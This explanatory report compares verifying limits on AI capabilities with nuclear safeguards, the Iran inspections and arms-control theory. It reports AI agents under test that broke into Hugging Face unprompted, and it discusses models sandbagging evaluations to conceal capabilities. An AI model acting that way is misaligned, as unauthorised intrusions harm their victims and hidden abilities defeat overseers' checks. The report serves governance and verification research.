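# Verifying limits on AI capabilities, and why undeclared ones are harder to detect than centrifuges or stockpiles

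## What a capability limit is and what checking one requires

A capability limit is a rule that an AI model must not be able to do a named thing, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks without human help. It differs from a cap on the computing used to train a model and from a ban on particular uses of the model. Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it by its purpose of making one party more confident that another is keeping to what they agreed. It is an open question whether anyone could gather enough evidence to verify a capability limit. The question is hard because a capability is a fact about what a model would do, and it has no size or location.

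The question became urgent in 2026, when developers of the most capable models began asking for a slower pace. In June Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company loosely modeled the mechanism on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and said that laboratories would need a credible way to show their compliance. In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

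On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) argued that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to control the results. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also warned that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. Verification matters because a rival who could hide a faster programme would gain from everyone else's restraint.

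### How a model comes to have a capability

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer's computers give the program a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the predictions are good. Nobody enters any skill by hand. A model that learns to predict program code and discussions of security flaws very well also learns a good deal about finding such flaws. That knowledge is spread across the same weights that hold its knowledge of grammar and recipes, so there is no separate part for an inspector to look for. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

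Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per word fragment, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

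The weights can keep changing after that. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but it can also strengthen a dangerous skill or undo the refusals. Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so an ability can pass between models without anyone copying the weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability or knowledge from a finished model.

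What a model can do also depends on how it is run and what tools it has. With the same weights, a model may fail a task if it has to answer at once but succeed if it can first write out thousands of words of reasoning, run code, read the error messages and try again. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, because it reflects only what one set of testers brought out with one set of tools.

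### Four things a rule may limit

An agreement can limit chips, training compute, a model's capabilities or how the model is used, and an inspector would need to check something different in each case.

An inspector checking chips has to find out how many there are and where they are. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with physical access could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, which leaves few places an uncounted supply could come from.

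To check a cap on training compute, an inspector must know what the chips have been doing. Workload verification means checking what known chips are computing, for example whether they are training a model or only running one. Much of this work is accounting for chip-hours. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 7 million hours for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days. If a data centre's operator can account for nearly all its chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. However, total compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart say they used compute thresholds because the field understood AI safety too poorly to discuss the rule they would have preferred.

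To check a capability limit, an inspector has to establish a property of the model itself. This requires confirming that the right model is being tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Engineers can make progress on confirming the model's identity, for instance with provable inference, a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from a given model without revealing its weights. The tests are the weak part. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved, because the science of evaluation was so young. In September 2026 Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution was still urging companies to invest in "scientifically valid" measurement, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. An inspector also can't determine a model's capabilities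 just by reading its file. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to others.

A rule on use concerns what people, or models acting for them, do. The inspector needs records of every copy of the model at work, since someone could use one unmonitored copy to break the rule undetected. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

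The limits that are easiest to negotiate may not be the easiest to verify. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. He thinks tests before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on self-improving models harder still, and a general pause hardest. But a general pause may well be easier to verify than a narrow ban, because large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while a single forbidden conversation occupies a few for minutes.

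*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification hardware, gives three examples of claims that tools now under construction might prove: that certain computers only run models and do not train them, that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. None of these claims states that a model lacks a capability. The second comes closest, but it assumes that the tests are sound.

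### Why "can" is harder to check than "did"

An agreement could ban models that can carry out a network intrusion unaided, or it could ban the intrusions themselves. One intrusion happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The attack had a victim, a date and a trail of messages, and METR, an independent evaluator, could afterwards estimate that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

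A model that could break into a network but never has leaves no such trail, so an inspector has to have it attempt a break-in under test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model attacks on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, compromised it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

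The runs show that the two Astra models can do the task under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence about its abilities, because they show only that it did not succeed in those attempts with those tools. If a model succeeds on average once in 20 independent tries, the chance that ten tries will all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and an inspector needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. These figures assume that the model does its best each time. If it reliably holds back, more tries of the same kind won't reveal the ability.

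The treaty's drafters would also have to define what counts as an intrusion. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from nuclear verification, calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)". In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network. A treaty that used that range as its test would have ruled out Mythos Preview in the spring, but one that used Zero Energy would still allow GPT-5.6 Sol. The drafters would have to say which version of a model the word "can" refers to as well, because AISI's results do not describe the public versions, which have their safeguards on.

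### How good a check has to be

Much of the vocabulary nuclear inspectors use to judge their work also applies to AI. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the rules require. Suppose a developer declares five models and reports that none of them can carry out an intrusion. An inspector can check whether the declaration is correct by testing those models, but the tests cannot show whether it is complete, because the developer may have a sixth model it didn't declare.

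Detection probability is the chance that a check finds a violation when there is one. Inspectors do not expect it to reach 100%. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, concedes in its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), that absolute assurance is impossible, and it aims for credible assurance instead. A false alarm is a finding that a party or model violated the rule when it did not. Raising the detection probability of a given test usually means accepting more false alarms. For example, if inspectors treat any partial progress towards an intrusion as a violation, they will miss fewer dangerous models but wrongly flag more harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, inspectors who test 200 permitted models should expect four false alarms.

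Timeliness means finding a violation in time to act on it. The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks on how long it estimates a state would need to make diverted material ready for a weapon. For AI, Wasil and colleagues want detection before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. That window may be short. Less than eight months separated the first success on AISI's small network from the results on Zero Energy, so an inspector who came once a year could have missed the whole change.

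### Undeclared and concealed capabilities

An undeclared capability is one that a model's owner has not reported though the rules require it. A concealed capability is one that a model has but does not show under test, whatever the cause. If a developer fails to report a model that would break into any network an inspector gave it, the capability is undeclared, but a single honest test would expose it. A developer who tests in good faith and finds nothing may still have a model with a concealed capability. The testers' tools may have been poor, someone may have trained the model to hide the ability, or the model may be sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability on a test.

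An inspector has to reckon with three cases, and the evidence that helps with one of them may be worthless for another.

The first is a hidden model, which the party leaves out of its declaration, as a state might leave out a secret enrichment plant. The party trains the model in secret, or steals or copies the weights of somebody else's. Inspectors can't test a model that nobody hands over, so any evidence has to come from outside it: from chips, electricity use, purchases or employees who talk.

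When a declared model has a concealed capability, by contrast, the inspector has the correct weights, but the tests don't reveal the capability. The declaration is incorrect, possibly without the owner's knowledge. Counting chips won't expose the problem. The inspector needs stronger elicitation or a way to find the capability in the weights.

The remaining case is a permitted model that is within the limit when inspected but exceeds it later because someone fine-tunes it, trains it on the outputs of a more capable model, or gives it better tools. An inspector with access to the copy in use could detect the extra training by comparing its weights with those of the inspected model, but this comparison would not detect better tools.

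## How undeclared centrifuges and stockpiles are found

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with incomplete declarations for half a century and have missed secret plants more than once. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and accepted inspections by the IAEA. Panda describes the agency's task as looking inside a single state to check that its civil nuclear programme really is civil. American and Soviet inspectors, by contrast, counted each other's missiles.

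The IAEA mainly tracks nuclear materials because getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are comparatively simple (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that a uranium bomb needs, so a state has to enrich the uranium, or raise that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

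### From the declaration to the inspection

The process starts when a state declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it has, where that material is and how each facility works. Inspectors then visit to check that the building matches the declared design, which they also use to choose where to take measurements and put cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, lists 22 declared facilities there and one smaller location.

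Material accounting is a kind of bookkeeping. For each part of a plant and each period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If measurements were perfect, the amount of material recorded and the amount measured would differ only if somebody had removed some. Fuel rods come close to this because inspectors can count them. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to measure, partly because some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, where the IAEA concedes that it is difficult to measure. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.5% is 40 kg, which is enough for several bombs.

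Inspectors therefore treat the balance as a statistical test. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, they plan for a 90% detection probability where they want a high chance of noticing missing material and 20% where they accept a low one. They usually set the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Even at 20% per check, five independent checks would catch a continuing violation with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

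Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records who moved what. The agency treats a broken seal as a possible anomaly even when no material is missing, and does the same when a state refuses to let inspectors in. An inspector only has to report that the agency can no longer rule out that a state took material for a weapon, without proving that it did.

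### Amounts and deadlines

The agency plans its checks around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. When the agency estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal weapon parts, it assumes that the state already has the workshops, has practised the process and has tested the rest of the weapon.

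The timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. The table takes its amounts and conversion times from the 2022 glossary and its timeliness goals from the 2001 edition. These goals apply to states where the agency has not been able to conclude that nothing is undeclared, and they can be longer in other states.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
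|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the goal for detection time is longer than the conversion time. An inspector who arrives on schedule every month could find that a state removed its highly enriched uranium metal four weeks earlier and has already made it into weapon parts.

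The amounts are open to criticism too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, stresses that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the American number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers it chronically underfunded already. The threshold depends partly on how much inspection member states are willing to fund.

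### What a secret enrichment plant needs

Most enrichment plants now use centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle contains a little more uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators connect many in a cascade, where each stage feeds the next.

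Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares x_F, x_P and x_W, the work is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. A state that starts with natural uranium at 0.7% uranium-235 and leaves 0.3% in the waste needs 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.007 − 0.003), or about 6,200 kg of natural uranium. The separative work formula gives about 5,400 SWU for this enrichment.

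The number of centrifuges the state needs depends on their design. If each supplies 5 SWU a year, about 1,080 can do the work in a year. With older machines that supply 1 SWU each, the state needs 5,400. At 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the plant would use about 540,000 kilowatt-hours over the year, roughly as much as fifty American homes. These rates are round figures for illustration, but the plant would not stand out on an electricity grid even if it used several times as much. A large AI training run, by comparison, draws many megawatts.

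Centrifuge plants are therefore hard to find from outside, and a state that already has partly enriched uranium needs a much smaller one. Most of the enrichment work is in the early stages, because so much uranium-238 has to be removed at the start. Making the same 27.8 kg from uranium at 60%, leaving waste at 20%, takes only about 62 SWU, roughly 1% of the work needed from natural uranium. A hundred of the 5-SWU machines could do that work in six or seven weeks.

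### Who found the plants that inspectors missed

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA focused on what states had declared. Baker finds that this approach repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The Iraqi programme became clear only after defeat in the 1991 Gulf War forced the government to admit inspectors with far wider powers. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research site where the agency regularly inspected the declared buildings.

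The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. One new method was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and laboratories check it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show the uranium's enrichment level. If a plant has declared that it enriches only to 5%, a particle at 60% needs an explanation. A swab therefore gives evidence of past work even after the material is gone. But inspectors have to swab the right place, so the method works best once they already suspect a particular building.

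The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved as a model in 1997, gives inspectors access to more places and more information. For example, a state that adopts it reports on its uranium mines and on exports of specialised equipment, and inspectors can visit locations other than its declared nuclear facilities. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

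Iran's case shows how much detection still depends on outside information. In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, exposed secret nuclear work, including the enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then carried out inspections and found that Iran had violated its obligations, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The older reporting rule normally required states to submit the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so they could do much of the construction before reporting it. A newer rule requires the design as soon as a state decides to build, but Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021.

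In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Their intelligence services had been watching the site, and Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it only days earlier.

Inspectors regularly use intelligence tips. Baker describes how national intelligence agencies volunteer what they have learned from spies and satellites, and inspectors compare it with their own more limited information before investigating the suspect site. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the United States has recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer and stressed that the agency's work had to stay confidential. Inspectors depend on the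 inspected state's cooperation and can lose some of it if the state suspects that they are helping its enemies.

Baker judges the modern system favourably overall. Its strongest version, which combines comprehensive agreements with the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure, and the programmes that the weaker system missed were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. This is evidence that verification can work, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and the record would not include a plant that nobody ever found.

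### What the agency knows about Iran's uranium now

On 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The common statement that Iran has enough for ten bombs if it enriches the material further comes from this calculation.

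The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors. In its June 2026 report, the agency could not give any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western powers believe most of the uranium enriched to 60% is still intact. This is a judgement about what probably survived the bombing, since nobody has measured the material since then.

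Satellites have filled only part of the gap. In commercial images, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to visit, and Iran refused. The agency can use images of vehicles to decide where to look, but it can't determine from them whether anyone moved the uranium.

The agency knows even less about Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors last had access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, so the agency can't say how many Iran has. As the arithmetic above shows, a state that has kept its 60% uranium needs relatively few centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade, and a few hundred could be missing from an inventory that inspectors have not checked for years.

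Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, but inspectors still have no way to check what the plant does. They planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

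Since new American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, which is far less useful for a weapon than the missing stock. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, but by the November report they had been unable to check Iran's for seventeen months.

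Iran told the agency that it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. Britain, France, Germany and the United States replied in a September statement that the agency has found no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). At the agency's November board meeting, the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The dispute fits Panda's view that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, since the agency has the instruments to measure the stockpile and says it could resume work at short notice.

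### Stockpiles that inspectors can count, and germs they can't

Some weapons are much easier to verify than enriched uranium because they are large and their owners have agreed to let inspectors see them. Under START I, a treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, each side could station inspectors around the clock at certain facilities on the other side. Wasil and colleagues note that these inspectors checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a treaty-limited item. A missile doesn't fit in a small container, so measuring what leaves a factory is a useful check.

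The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar approach to chemical stockpiles. Members declare their weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons count them and watch their destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. If one member suspects another of having undeclared weapons, it can ask the organisation for a challenge inspection, which can start within 12 hours of notice and which the suspected state has no right to refuse.

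Destroying everything on a list doesn't prove that the list was complete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of the weapons it declared. But Syria later used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspections, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. States report voluntarily and consult one another when they suspect a violation. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it feared for companies' proprietary information. The Soviet Union signed the convention but ran a large secret weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. The first senior scientist to expose it, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the ban took effect.

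Nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories under the convention, so the case is little evidence of how well inspection for biological weapons can work. Still, inspectors would have had a harder job than their nuclear colleagues. A laboratory can grow a large amount of a germ from a tiny sample in days, using fermenters that vaccine makers also use. An inspector who measured every vial on Monday could not calculate from that how much there should be on Friday.

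### Five properties that help an inspector

Nuclear inspectors benefit from several physical facts about their subject, and each makes a different kind of evidence possible.

Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. Few places supply them, and exporting states agreed long ago to require safeguards on what they sell. Chemical weapons are harder to track because many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. Dangerous germs are harder still because many of them occur in nature.

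Centrifuges need specialized parts, and a factory that orders those parts in large numbers has few innocent reasons to do so. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, therefore keeps lists of sensitive goods. Tracking purchases is less useful once a country can make the parts itself. Iran now can, so when the International Atomic Energy Agency lost access to Iran's workshops in 2021, this did lasting damage to its knowledge of the country's centrifuge production.

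Production is also slow. In the example above, a plant with 1,080 centrifuges needed a year to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, and the state would have to build the plant first. During that time, suppliers can reveal the project, employees can defect and satellites can photograph the construction site. Both Natanz and Fordow became public before they had produced material for a bomb. A stock of uranium enriched to 60% removes most of this delay, so a monthly check matters more for that stock than for low-enriched fuel.

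Enrichment leaves uranium dust that can remain in a building long after the centrifuges are gone, and inspectors can use it to check a state's account of its past activities. This works only if the state lets them in. Iran has refused inspectors access to its bombed plants, so they can't use the technique there for now.

Finally, nobody can copy uranium. If a state moves 25 kg from a declared store to a secret one, the declared store is 25 kg short, so inspectors can detect the diversion from the accounts even when they don't know where the material went. This still helps in Iran, where almost everything else has failed. If inspectors return, they will know they have to account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If Iran shows them only 400 kg, it will have to explain the missing 40.9 kg.

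## Three views on whether the limits can be verified

Inspectors can detect a missing kilogram of uranium by checking accounts, but this method does not reveal a copied AI model. People who have studied AI agreements draw different conclusions from this. Sceptics think nobody can verify a capability limit. Others would verify the computing used to produce a model as a proxy for its capability, because chips are physical objects. A third group would have inspectors test the models themselves, as outside evaluators already do at some companies.

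### Why sceptics think nobody can check

Copying a model is fast and costs almost nothing. If a model has 100 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 200 gigabytes, which someone could copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. The original would stay in place, so an inspector who returned to the declared data centre would find nothing missing and couldn't tell whether there were no hidden copies or a thousand. Running a model doesn't use up its weights either, so inspectors have no equivalent of the material accounting used for nuclear stockpiles.

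The same model can also serve both permitted and forbidden uses. One that finds security flaws for a company to fix can find the same flaws for an intruder. Secret uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can detect, but a model's weights are the same whether its owner uses them for defence or attack. Requiring developers to remove the skill would take it away from defenders too.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification overall, but they agree with the sceptics that proving an absence is difficult. A state can easily prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, as with a nuclear test, but no demonstration proves that it lacks a capability. It might give a very credible account of what one research team does and still have great difficulty showing that no other team exists.

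### Why states refuse the access that would settle it

States seldom agree to let inspectors look anywhere they like. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, suggest this is because access that reassures one government also lets it learn things about the other that would be useful in a war or an arms race.

They make the argument with a mathematical model of two states. One could arm in secret, and the other watches it. Under a deal, the first state doesn't arm, and the second rewards it with better terms in their other disputes. Without inspections, the deal holds only if

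δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, W is what the cheating state would get once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, k is the cost of the work, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the current one. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and τ is the chance that the other state notices the secret work. The cheating state loses its reward if the work succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if the work fails and the other state notices anyway.

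As an invented example, suppose two states have a total value of 10 to share. War would give the watching state 5 and the other 3, and destroy the remaining 2. If the other state cheats, it could get 8 once armed. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and k is 0.1, the watching state needs at least a 31% chance of detecting secret work in each period. Monitoring has to be better if a cheat is likely to succeed faster, so raising λ to 0.3 raises the minimum to 56%.

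Often spies and satellites can't reach the required level of detection, so the first state has to let inspectors in. Suppose that λ is 0.2 again and that each extra ten percentage points of detection shifts 0.2 of the war payoff from the inspected state to the inspecting one. Detection must now be at least 41% to deter cheating and at most 56%, because beyond that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If inspections shift twice as much of the payoff, the minimum rises to 61% and the maximum falls to 28%, so no deal is possible.

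Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections reveal nothing except whether a state is cheating, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Much of the engineering work on AI verification is an attempt to get close to that condition.

Coe and Vaynman's main modern case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to a fear that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in arms negotiations between the great powers in the interwar years and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

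The mathematical model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, which favors inspectors. Tests of AI models do produce false alarms, and a state that expects to be wrongly accused has another reason to keep inspectors out.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, which sites are used for national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

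### Missiles, germs and AI on two scales

The trade-off must be worse for some technologies than for others, because otherwise there would be no arms control. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the differences with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on the technology's physical features, how much military and civilian development differ, where and how states deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert one version into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely.

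Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is high, close inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", because inspectors need deep access, which would reveal too much for states to accept.

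They coded 24 weapons technologies on both scales and compared the results with the history of negotiations. The table shows four of them, with their forecast for AI.

| Technology | Can outsiders distinguish military from civilian use? | How widespread is its use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Narrow | American and Soviet limits, at first without inspections |
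| Production of nuclear material | No | Narrow | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with intrusive inspections |
| Naval vessels | Yes | Wide | Treaties in 1922 and 1930 that states checked through their own intelligence |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Wide | A ban with no inspectors |
| AI (forecast) | No | Wide and growing | No verifiable limits on capability |

Limits on long-range missiles gradually became easier to verify. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on these missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme. The Americans asked for extensive inspections of both programmes, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, while the missiles had moved into underground silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the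 United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

Biotechnology, by contrast, had few uses before the molecular biology of the 1950s, but now a large industry with trade secrets to protect uses it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and they consider it flawed because nobody can verify compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone as well. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones from the outside, with any clue to their purpose hidden in the code. An inspector would need access to the inner workings, which states would refuse for fear of exposing other weapons and commercial products. They recommend agreements on behaviour instead, and accept that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

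This argument is serious, but the evidence for it is weaker for AI than for the older technologies. AI wasn't one of the 24 cases. The study covered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that enhance weapons, which is largely how its authors describe AI. They also had in mind a rule that separates military from civilian systems. A capability limit could instead ban a dangerous ability in every model, whoever owns it. Inspectors would still need access to the model, but they wouldn't need to know what its owner intended. The missile case also shows that distinguishability can change, so it is worth looking for some part of AI that outsiders can already see.

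### Why others would count the computing

Supporters of compute verification think chips are the part of AI development that inspectors can see. The approach goes back to *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that AI chips should occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are training. An inspector could later re-run parts of the declared training and check that the results match.

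Harack and colleagues reason that developing AI takes data, algorithms and chips, and only the chips are physical. They also think agreements last longer when they govern the sources of power, such as coal and steel, rather than the tanks made with them. Coe and Vaynman give a similar example from nuclear policy. A ban on producing weapons material, which takes a few large plants, is easier to monitor than a ban on turning that material into bombs, which a state could do at many military bases.

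Since TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, inspectors could in principle learn how many exist and where they go. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for secret data centres. A developer can spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention, but every site needs chips from the same narrow supply chain. If export controls concentrate the chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part in verification.

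Accounting for chip-hours gives inspectors something like a nuclear plant's material balance, but how well it works depends on the size of the forbidden run. Suppose a country has a million chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They supply 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly 700 million of those hours, or 8%, so inspectors who had accounted for 95% could rule it out. But more than sixty runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, at 7 million hours each, would fit into the unexplained 5%.

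Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposal to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would first check that owners had described their declared computing accurately and that the resulting models had the required properties. They would then look for undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres.

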